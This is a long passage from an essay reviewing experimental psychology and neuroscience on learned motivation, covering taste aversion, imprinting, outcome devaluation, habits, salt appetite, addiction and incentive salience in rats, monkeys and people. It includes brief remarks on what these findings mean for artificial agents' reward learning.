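These findings from the 1950s refute the version of drive mapping in which everything comes from hunger, thirst, pain and sex, but none of them shows that learning created a new source of reward. They make a version with a longer list of drives more plausible, though that version predicts less unless there are limits on what each drive can attach to.

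### What a sick rat learns to avoid

Experimenters soon found such limits. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) let rats drink sweetened water from a tube that set off a light and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats sick and gave others electric shocks. Later they offered the rats sweet water without the light and click, and plain water with both. The rats that had been sick avoided the sweet water but drank the plain water. The shocked rats did the reverse.

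This was a surprise because many theorists assumed that an animal could connect any cue it noticed with any outcome that followed. Failure to notice a cue can't explain the result, because the shocked rats learned to avoid the light and the sick ones learned to avoid the taste. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. His group then repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and sickness made them avoid a certain taste.

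The original evidence still had a gap, because sickness might make rats wary of sweet tastes even if no sweet taste had preceded it, and shock might likewise make them wary of lights and noises. Michael Domjan, in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, agrees that the 1966 study lacked important controls and describes how his laboratory later supplied them. In 1982 he and Gary Gemberling also found that one-day-old rats learned selectively, connecting taste with sickness and the texture of the floor with shock. Rats that young had hardly had time to learn from experience which causes go with which effects.

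The pattern also varies between species. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues made quail sick after the birds drank water that was both blue and sour. The quail, which find their food largely by sight, afterwards avoided the colour more than the taste.

### Coins treated as food, and fear from films

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) they described a raccoon that had learned to drop a coin into a box for food. When they required it to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes, and dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank did it eagerly for some weeks, then began dropping the coins and rooting at them along the way. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift".

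The raccoon handled the coins much as raccoons rub and dip food, which suggests that it hadn't come to want coins for their own sake, even though it looked like a miser. The Brelands first suspected that their pig wasn't hungry enough, but the rooting got stronger when they made it hungrier. Hunger was still driving the behaviour, even though the pig was missing meals because of it.

These were trainers' observations, without control groups. William Timberlake and colleagues followed them up in 1982 with rats and ball bearings. Rats picked up and chewed the bearings more when the bearings predicted food, even if doing so delayed the food. The animals had apparently come to treat the coins and bearings like food. This is a stronger effect than the one in the token experiments with chimpanzees, but it still involves a drive the animals already had and the actions that go with it.

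Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found similar limits on what monkeys learn to fear. Monkeys raised in laboratories are usually not afraid of snakes, but many become afraid after watching a frightened wild-born monkey react to one. In a 1989 study, they edited videotapes so that the same display of fear appeared to be a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake tape became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower tape did not become afraid of flowers. In later work, monkeys learned about pictures of snakes and flowers equally well when the pictures signalled food, so the flowers were not just harder to notice.

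The films show that fear attaches to some things more readily than others, but a monkey might well learn to fear flowers if they were paired with a painful shock. The evidence on people is also weaker than textbooks often suggest. Arne Öhman's experiments in the 1970s seemed to show that learned reactions to pictures of snakes and spiders are unusually slow to extinguish, but a 2018 review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found limited support for the claim.

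### Specialised learners or built-in expectations?

Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, holds roughly that each drive has its own learning system. He describes systems for food, fear, disgust and so on that learn by different rules. People may need several exposures to learn to like a new taste, but a single bout of vomiting can put them off chicken. He suggests that nausea starts a search of memory for the recent food most likely to have caused it.

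However, a single general learner could produce Garcia and Koelling's results if it started out with the right expectations. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two possible causes after some evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first cause is the true one than if the second is. In the experiment the taste and the light always came together, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the rat's starting odds. Suppose the rat starts with odds of 9 to 1 that sickness comes from a taste rather than a light. After getting sick it still has those odds, so it avoids the taste. If it starts with odds of 1 to 9 that shock comes from the taste, it avoids the light after a shock. A single learning rule can therefore explain both results if the rat has a different built-in expectation for sickness than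 for shock.

Such a learner should change its mind after enough contrary evidence. Suppose the experimenter makes the rat sick only after the light has come on without the taste, and each such episode is three times as probable if the light is to blame. If the odds that the taste is to blame start at 9 to 1, two episodes make them even, and two more bring them to 1 to 9. Rats can learn to avoid places where they have been sick, although this usually takes more trials than with tastes. This fits the general learner, but a specialised system with a weak connection between places and sickness would produce the same behaviour. Carruthers doubts that a general Bayesian learner without built-in expectations could explain the animal data, but this is not an objection to a learner that has them.

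In 1983 Marcia Pelchat and colleagues paired a taste with sickness in some rats and with shock in others. Both groups learned to avoid the taste, but only the rats that had been sick gaped at it, as rats do when something tastes bitter. Those rats seem to have acquired a disgust for the taste, while the shocked rats seem to have acquired a fear of the shock that followed it. So even if one general system learns what causes what, the drives that act on this learning respond in different ways.

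Both explanations are versions of drive mapping, since the motive in each case is an old one. They also leave open whether a goal can become independent of the drive that attached to it. The choice between them matters more for designing artificial agents than for the dispute over new goals. If animals rely on built-in expectations about causes, an artificial agent given an animal's rewards but not those expectations would learn to avoid quite different things.

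### Imprinting

Filial imprinting is the clearest case of an innate tendency whose object comes from experience. A newly hatched duckling or chick approaches and follows a conspicuous moving thing, normally its mother, and soon prefers it to others. Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him, and later experimenters got birds to follow boxes, balls and flashing lights.

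This learning doesn't require food. In 1960 Neil Peterson showed that ducklings would peck a disc to see a moving object they had imprinted on. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that chicks and ducklings will also work to turn on a flashing light before they have imprinted on anything, so conspicuous objects are somewhat rewarding from the start. The birds also favor some objects over others. Gabriel Horn and Mark Johnson found that chicks reared in the dark soon come to prefer things with the head and neck of a hen.

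Birds can often transfer their following to a new object if they live with it for long enough, although Lorenz thought that imprinting was irreversible. Sexual preferences seem harder to shift. Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches, and the males later courted Bengalese females. Some then lived with females of their own species and bred with them. When Immelmann gave them a choice again, even years later, they still mostly courted Bengalese finches. Other researchers have since found that a male's first experience of courtship can still alter the preference he formed in the nest.

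Immelmann's zebra finches are a problem for the test in which a drive is satisfied in another way to see whether the goal fades. The males had mated and raised young with other zebra finches, yet they still preferred the species that had raised them. But this preference only directs courtship, and a male with no sexual motivation would have no use for it, so it is an object for an old drive rather than a new source of reward. Early experience had fixed which species the drive was directed at, and later success with other partners did little to change that. Predicting a male's choice of mate therefore requires knowing which species raised him as well as his innate drives.

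## What animals do when their needs change, since 1981

From about 1980, experimental psychologists ran real versions of the test in which a rat eats a large meal before it can work for tokens again. In this method, called outcome devaluation, they can make a reward less attractive with either a meal or sickness.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the best-known early experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind from time to time, regardless of what the rats did. Then, while the rats had no access to the lever, the experimenters let them eat one of the two foods and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Half of the rats received the injections after eating the food they had worked for, and the other half after eating the free food. After several such pairings, the rats could press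 the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had got sick from the food they worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been sick equally often, so nausea in general can't explain the difference. Because no food came during the test, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. Hull's formula, in which the strength of a response is habit times drive, doesn't predict the difference, since both groups had the same history of rewarded presses and were equally hungry.

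Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed. The rats were pressing to get a particular outcome, and they pressed less when that outcome lost its value, as the drive-mapping account predicts.

### Habits in rats and people

Long training can change the result. In 1982 Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500 before he made the food repulsive. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. Their pressing had become a habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers without the animal representing the outcome. Rats also form habits more readily when food becomes available at intervals than when more presses bring more food. Under the interval schedule, pressing faster gains them little.

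An overtrained rat presses out of habit, not because it has come to like pressing for its own sake. A habit is not a goal, old or new, because the animal isn't trying to bring about any outcome. Long training doesn't seem to erase what the rat knows about the food. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross overtrained rats and then temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain. The rats went back to pressing less for a devalued food.

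Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another way that long training could make an animal insensitive to devaluation. Its expectation of the reward may become vaguer, so that it works for something tasty rather than a particular pellet. Similarly, the smell of cooking in the street can make people hungry even when they can't tell what the dish is. Peter Holland's results with overtrained rats (2004) fit this idea. After he devalued a food, a signal for it made the rats put their heads into the food dish less than before, but it still made them work harder at the action that used to earn the food. If Dayan and Berridge are right, some behavior that looks habitual is still directed at a goal, though a less specific one.

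Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control*, argue that people have the same two kinds of control as rats, and that these depend on matching circuits in the brain. In an experiment they published with Elizabeth Tricomi that year, people pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. The evidence that repetition turns actions into habits is still weaker for people than for rats.

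In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which overtraining failed to produce habits. Two were attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In two others, people pressed keys to avoid something unpleasant, and in the fifth they had to stop responding for rewards that had lost their value. Eva Pool and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in four laboratories, published in 2022, and again found no overall effect of more training. People with little stress did seem to become more habitual with training, but this came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

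Other methods have worked better. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise for several days pressing particular keys in response to symbols, and then swapped some of the keys. When people had to answer within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the right one. Rani Gera, Segev Barak and Tom Schonberg gave people a phone app that they could open at any hour to win rewards. Those who had used it for longer were less sensitive to devaluation.

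So people do form habits, though researchers have had trouble producing them in the laboratory by repetition alone, and some last only until the person has a moment to think. Habit is a good explanation of why Allport's rats ran to the food box when they were full, but a poor one of why his student becomes absorbed in a subject for life, because the student keeps finding new ways to pursue it.

### The full rat that kept working for food

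Even goal-directed rats often fail to adjust when their needs change. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat as much as they liked before a test in which the lever delivered no pellets. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones unless they had eaten the pellets on a full stomach before training began, in which case they pressed less.

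Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same thing with thirst. For six days, their 32 rats alternated between thirst, after 22.5 hours without water, and free access to water. Half tasted a flavoured sweet or starchy drink only on the thirsty days, and the other half only on the days with free water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while they were thirsty. Before a test in which the lever gave no drink, the experimenters gave half of each group free access to water.

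| When the rats first tasted the drink | State during the test | Presses in the test, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

Having enough water reduced pressing only in rats that had already tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty. (The other rats that weren't thirsty did not differ reliably from the thirsty groups in their raw number of presses, so the 107 doesn't mean that water made them keener.) When the lever delivered the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups. So the drink was worth less to both, but the rats in the second row had apparently not known it.

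Lopez and colleagues used another 36 rats to test whether tasting a drink when not thirsty just made rats less lively in that state. Each rat had a lever that earned one drink and a chain that earned another, and had tasted one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not. In a test when they weren't thirsty, the rats worked less at the action for the drink they had tasted in that state, so they had learned something about that particular drink.

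Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had already found a similar failure when they changed the *kind* of need. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for dry food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without either reward. Although sugar water was the better choice for a thirsty rat, the rats favoured the action that had earned it only if they had previously had both rewards while thirsty.

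In incentive learning, an animal learns how good an outcome is in a given state of need by consuming it in that state. Edward Tolman had argued for a similar idea in 1949. Because rats need this experience, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food after a meal has not necessarily formed a habit.

Incentive learning may explain part of the apparent effect of overtraining. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that after long training, a little experience of eating the pellets when full no longer reduced rats' pressing. They traced this to the large number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to how many times they had pressed. With more experience of eating the pellets when full, even the overtrained rats pressed less.

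The rule that rats need direct experience has exceptions. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats trained while thirsty favoured an action that earned sugar water over one that earned salt water as soon as they became hungry. Thirsty rats tend to eat less, so these rats may have been partly hungry when they first drank the sugar water. Later experimenters found that rats trained while hungry also adjust at once when they become thirsty, if the sugar water is weak enough. Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

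Rats can also need a second taste of a food that made them sick before they work less for it. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson made rats sick once after they drank a sugar solution. The rats went on pressing a lever for the solution unless they could taste it again before the test. Adams and Dickinson's rats would have been able to do this, because they ate the food again each time the experimenters paired it with sickness. The second taste may not always be necessary, since Robert Rescorla reported in 1992 that a single pairing was enough to reduce pressing.

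Dickinson has described the same thing happening to him. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His search was goal-directed, but it relied on an old estimate of how good watermelon would be.

### The first craving for salt

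The rats in these experiments seemed to need experience before a new bodily state could change what they worked for. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, found a case where the change was immediate.

Researchers put tubes into the mouths of 12 rats and squirted in a solution about three times as salty as seawater, which rats won't normally drink. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of one wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did. After at least 50 trials, the rats were turning away from the salt lever and sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

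The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. As far as they knew, the rats had never lacked salt before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went up to it within a few seconds and sniffed and nibbled it. The lever did not deliver any salt during this part of the test, so the rats had not found out that salt would now taste good. They still pushed the lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

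Five days later, when the rats had restored their salt balance, they were much less attracted to the lever. They had drunk a weaker salt solution in the meantime but had not tasted the very strong one again.

A stored value can't explain this, because the squirts had made the lever's value negative, and it should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again. Somebody who knew every reward and punishment in a rat's life, but nothing about its innate need for salt, would have predicted that the rat would run away from the lever.

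A result from only 12 rats would be less convincing alone, but this one agrees with older findings. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe experiments in which rats tasted salt mixed with a sour or bitter liquid. When the rats later became short of salt for the first time, they sought out the liquid and drank it even without salt in it. Berridge traces the general idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the body's current state, much as the pleasantness of food does.

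Zhang and colleagues offered a formula for the change. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

value now = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ (kappa) stands for its present bodily state. In the state in which it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a cue with a learned value of −3 is still worth −3. If a lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the cue is suddenly worth 2. Multiplying −3 by a positive number would never have made it attractive, which is why the formula adds something.

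The formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it, as Dayan and Berridge point out. The state must affect the salt lever and not the sugar lever. A record of how good or bad each lever had been is not enough to produce that difference, so the rats must also have learned that one lever meant *salt*.

### Why only some learned values change at once

Lopez's rats had to learn what a drink was worth in a new state of need, while Robinson and Berridge's rats behaved as if they already knew what salt was worth. An obvious explanation is that salt is a special case. Animals can die without it, so evolution would have favored an innate response that does not depend on trying salt when deficient.

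This is probably part of the answer, but experiments in which rats had to *work* for salt had different results. Dickinson and colleagues gave two groups of rats both salt water and plain water in the same box. One group got the salt water by pressing a lever, while the plain water came without pressing. For the other group, this was reversed. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed more than they otherwise would have. But they pressed equally often, and if the rats had been pressing to get salt, the group whose lever used to produce it should have pressed more. Being in a place where salt had often arrived seems to have made the rats more active in general, and pressing the lever was one thing they could do there. According to Robinson and Berridge, rats direct their actions at salt only once they have tasted it while short of salt.

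The effect of a change in hunger also depends on how close the animal is to the reward. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach food pellets. Rats that had trained hungry and had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach still pressed the lever often when full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained on a full stomach pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Flap opening changed with hunger even when the rats had not eaten the pellets in their new state, but lever pressing did not.

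The flap might have smelled of food, which could have put off a full rat. But Balleine and colleagues (1995) found a similar difference when rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get food. Incentive learning mattered more for the first action than for the one just before the food. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine concluded that hunger and thirst control actions through two processes. One works through places and signals that the animal associates with the reward, and the other through what it has learned about the value of the outcome.

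Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a similar explanation as part of a wider model of motivation, in which the brain learns two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a plan or situation is. This estimate can take thirst into account, but the brain has to learn from experience how thirst changes the value of sugar water. The second is a set of specific predictions about the body, for example that salt is about to reach the tongue. In his model, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem evaluate these specific predictions against the body's current needs. If the body is low on salt and the brain predicts salt, the circuits make the situation attractive, even if the animal has never been short of salt before.

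A change of need can therefore alter behaviour by either route. Byrnes suggests that the specific predictions fade quickly when time, distraction or further steps separate a cue from the reward, while the general estimate covers longer gaps. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever signal ended, which was soon enough for the innate circuits to respond. A rat that presses for sugar water has to walk to the dispenser and open a flap before it drinks. The specific prediction is weak when the rat presses, so its behaviour depends on the general estimate, which experience has not yet adjusted for thirst. At the flap, the reward is close enough for the specific prediction to work again.

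This simple idea explains many results, although Byrnes designed it to fit several of them. In January 2026 he qualified it, adding that some bodily predictions in people must reach further than he had suggested. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, just thinking about eating more would presumably have made him feel sick. Byrnes also allows that the salt rats might have generalised from earlier experience, because they had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food.

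Dayan and Berridge's explanation overlaps with Byrnes's. They propose that the salt lever led the rats to expect a salty taste, and that the brain recalculated how good that taste would be in their present state. They call this a form of model-based evaluation. Byrnes objects to using the word "model" for both innate circuits and an animal's learned picture of the world, but on the salt experiment he and they disagree more about the label than about what happened. A 1982 experiment supports both explanations. Rats whose neocortex had been removed could still change their response to what they had learned about salt, which suggests that older parts of the brain can make this adjustment. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the process still works when the taste is delayed. An experimenter could put several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt of salt water, and if Byrnes is right,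 the rats' instant attraction to the lever should become much weaker.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan offered a more distinct alternative in 2005, proposing that rats know more about the new value than they show. In their account, the part of a thirsty rat's brain that plans ahead can work out that sugar water is now better, but its estimate is uncertain because the situation is new. The stored value doesn't have this uncertainty, so it controls lever pressing until the rat has tasted sugar water while thirsty. This could also explain the rats' behaviour at the flap, because planning one step ahead leaves less room for error than planning several. On this view, the rats that fail to adjust are acting on habit, whereas on Byrnes's view they may be pursuing an outcome whose value they have not updated.

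Drug experiments give some support to the idea of two separate processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that blocking receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped a signal for reward from making rats work harder but left incentive learning normal. If the two kinds of experiment differed only in how certain the rats felt, there would be no obvious reason for the drug to affect only one. But dopamine is unlikely to be the whole mechanism for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, an area that contributes to motivation, did not change the animals' appetite for salt.

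Whichever explanation is right, the salt experiment is very good evidence for drive mapping. The rats suddenly wanted something they had always avoided, and this required only an innate need and a fact they had already learned. The lever-pressing experiments show that some learned values stay the same for a time after the drive changes. These values are still far from a new source of reward, because the rats correct them after tasting the food or drink in their new state. The evidence for instant change is strongest for salt, and needs such as company or safety may not work the same way.

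For an artificial agent that acts on stored values, the closest comparison is with the lever, not the salt, because a new reward function doesn't change the agent's behavior until it is trained further. An agent that plans by applying the current reward function to the outcomes it predicts can change its behavior at once, but only if it represents those outcomes in enough detail. If it had learned only that the lever led to something bad, and not that it led to something salty, it couldn't use the new reward function to revalue the lever.

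## Cravings that outlast their reward, since 1974

Rats soon work less for a drink once they learn that it is worth less to them. But some people with an addiction keep seeking a drug that they no longer enjoy much and sincerely want to give up, and many who have stopped start again months later. Nobody is born wanting heroin, so addiction is a good place to look for a motive that experience created rather than just redirected.

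Richard Solomon, whose dogs had kept jumping long after the shocks ended, proposed an explanation with John Corbit in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974). They began by observing that strong feelings tend to give way to their opposites, and that repetition shifts the balance between the two. First-time parachutists are often terrified during the jump and look stunned for several minutes after landing. Experienced ones are at most tense or eager during the jump and feel exhilarated afterwards, sometimes for hours. With opiates, the pleasant part comes first. New users feel a rush, then craving and discomfort as the drug wears off. After several weeks of regular use, the rush is gone, and the craving is intense and lasts much longer.

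In the theory, whatever arouses a strong feeling starts a primary process, *a*, which sets off an opposing process, *b*. The person feels the difference, a − b. The opposing process starts late and fades slowly. It also gets stronger with use and weaker with disuse, while the primary process hardly changes. Suppose a dose of a drug produces an *a* of 10. If *b* reaches 3 in a new user, the user feels 7 while the drug is working and −3 once it stops. If regular use raises *b* to 9, the user feels only 1 from the same dose and −9 afterwards. The quickest way to relieve that bad feeling is another dose, which strengthens *b* further.

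Dogs' heart rates follow this pattern. During the first few ten-second shocks, some dogs' hearts sped up by 150 beats a minute, then slowed to 20 or 30 beats below normal and recovered within about a minute. After several sessions, the shock barely raised the heart rate, but the dip afterwards was much deeper and could last two to five minutes.

According to Solomon and Corbit, none of this requires the animal to learn what leads to what. A person who received morphine repeatedly without knowing it would still suffer when it stopped. Solomon (1980) wrote in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* that such after-effects generate "new motives". The distress is new, but the person already wanted distress to end, and the drug is a new way to end it. The parachutists' behavior looks more like Allport's functional autonomy, because they may need social pressure to make their first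 jumps and none later on. But they still find jumping exhilarating, so it is better described as a new source of a pleasure they could already feel.

Solomon and Corbit thought that some feelings, such as nausea and the mild pleasure of marijuana, have no opposing process, and they admitted that they had no principle for predicting which feelings have one. If the only evidence for an opposing process is the craving it is supposed to explain, the explanation is circular, a weakness that McDougall's critics would have recognised.

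Relapse is a bigger problem, because if people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, they should lose the motive once withdrawal ends. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that many relapse anyway, often without being in distress. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Robinson of the salt experiment.) They cite a study of cocaine users whose symptoms after stopping were modest and short-lived, with no sign of lasting disturbance over 28 days. Solomon and Corbit's partial answer was that other unhappy states, or places associated with being without the drug, could bring the craving back. That doesn't explain why good news, such as a promotion, is also said to set off relapses.

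### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet. They destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains most involved in reward. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, and would have starved without help. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they did not appear to like it more.

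Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that dopamine gives a reward or its cue, which catches the animal's attention and draws it closer. Berridge distinguishes this from ordinary desire, in which a person thinks of an outcome and wants it. The two usually occur together, but not always. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that they were choosing both equally and that both were placebos. Since they did not think they were choosing cocaine, it is doubtful that getting it was their goal.

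In 1993 Robinson and Berridge combined this distinction with the finding that repeated doses of a drug, especially in binges with gaps between them, can make the dopamine system *more* reactive to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitisation, occurs only in some individuals but can last for years. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not liking, these individuals come to want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before. Suppose the pull of a cue is its learned value multiplied by the reactivity of the system. A cue with a learned value of 4 then has a pull of 4 when reactivity is 1, and 12 when drugs have raised reactivity to 3.

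The theory doesn't require pleasure to fade, though some critics have supposed that it does. Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame for this misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Some of the best human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients who don't take medication are less prone to addictions than other people. But up to 45 per cent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or look at pornography. Withdrawal does not easily explain these urges, since patients can have them while the drug is working. Although these urges are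 new, the drugs seem to have amplified interests that are common in people anyway, as we would expect if a stronger dopamine system boosts existing motives.

### The rats that gnaw the lever

A simple experiment with food shows how a cue becomes attractive. A lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a tray, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, learn to go to the tray when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff and gnaw it, although this gains them nothing.

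In a 2011 study, Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of the two kinds of rat over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew while the response to the food shrank. This shift didn't occur in goal-trackers, even though they had learned equally well that the lever meant food. Blocking dopamine receptors during training kept rats from learning to approach the lever, but goal-trackers tested later without the drug had still learned to approach the tray.

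Many researchers think dopamine signals the prediction error that drives learning in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If so, the dopamine response should move from food to lever in any rat that has learned the connection. Flagel's results suggest instead that dopamine makes the lever attractive, not just informative. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* (2019) complicated this contrast by showing that one type of dopamine receptor, D1, is needed for learning to approach the tray as well. A 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, still finds that the evidence fits the incentive explanation better than prediction error alone.

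Rats' responses to unreliable cues are further evidence that attraction depends on more than expected reward. Rats are more strongly attracted to a lever that leads to food half the time than to one that always does, even though by the Rescorla–Wagner rule the unreliable lever should end up with about half the value.

Sign-tracking is still poor evidence that animals acquire new goals. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* notes that it depends on the animal's drive state and on the status of the reward. The rat treats the lever somewhat like food, as the Brelands' raccoon treated its coins, so hunger has attached to a new object. Researchers disagree about whether sign-trackers are slower than other rats to change their behavior when the food loses its value or stops coming. If they are, this would be another case of a learned value that persists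 without being recalculated, but not an independent source of reward.

The same tendency may be a risk factor for addiction. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, a July 2026 review, reports that sign-trackers are more likely to escalate their drug use. Robinson and Berridge see a human parallel in drug users who search the floor for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug.

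### The rod that hurt

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out an object that only hurt them, unlike the lever, which led to food. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

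Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Most also kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats touched it an average of five times in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. By the third day they spent an average of 81 seconds nibbling or chewing it. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each. In another box without the rod, stimulated rats worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with it.

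The laser does not seem to have just dulled the pain, since the rats flinched at each shock, and the same stimulation made them freeze more at a tone that signalled an unavoidable shock. It also seems unlikely that they put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser. Only 4 of 19 rats in the shock-rod group worked much for the laser alone, and a similar rod that switched on the laser but gave no shock did not attract them.

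Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and found a stronger effect. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than 2 for controls. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 receptors was enough to produce the effect. This time, however, roughly 60 per cent of the rats worked for the laser alone, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Berridge reply that the rats that would not work for the laser were almost as attracted to the rod. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the test could easily have missed a moderate one. They argue more persuasively that a rat could have avoided the shocks and still received the laser by hovering near the rod without touching it, and none did.

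The attraction depended heavily on the laser. When Nguyen and Berridge turned it off for a day, shocks fell to two or three a session, and when they turned it on again, shocks rose to about 11. In the 2020 experiment, rats without the laser also began to kick bedding at the rod. They had evidently learned that the rod was dangerous but had approached it anyway.

### A new goal, or an old system with a new target?

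The rod is hard to explain by drive mapping. It neither satisfied hunger nor relieved distress, so "wanting" can evidently attach to something that meets no need. Addiction can come close to this when a person keeps pursuing a drug that brings little pleasure and is not needed to relieve withdrawal. Allport could fairly have called this a motive that had become independent of its origin.

A defender of drive mapping can reply that the brain system producing the "wanting" is old. Stimulated rats that pursued the rod showed increased activity in several of the same brain regions as rats whose laser stimulation was paired with sugar or cocaine. The reply is right about the system, but a brain system is not a drive. The dopamine system contributes to the pursuit of food, sex and drugs, and nothing in particular satisfies it, as food satisfies hunger. If every motive that used this system counted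 as an old drive, drive mapping would be impossible to refute.

The rod behaved like a new source of reward while the laser was on, but its attraction mostly disappeared within one session without the laser, so it is not an independent goal. The sound that rats worked to hear is best classed as having a learned value. Drugs differ from both because they act directly on the reward system from the first dose. A drug is therefore a new object for an existing system, and the learned values of its cues have an exaggerated pull.

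Craving that persists over months of abstinence is also weaker evidence than it seems. Extinction requires meeting the cue without the reward, and a former user who avoids dealers and needles never learns that they no longer lead to a dose, much as Allport's sailor never went to sea without pay. Cravings also depend on whether the drug is available. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight, but begin to as landing approaches. And if a former user does relapse, the drug still works, which confirms the cue's value.

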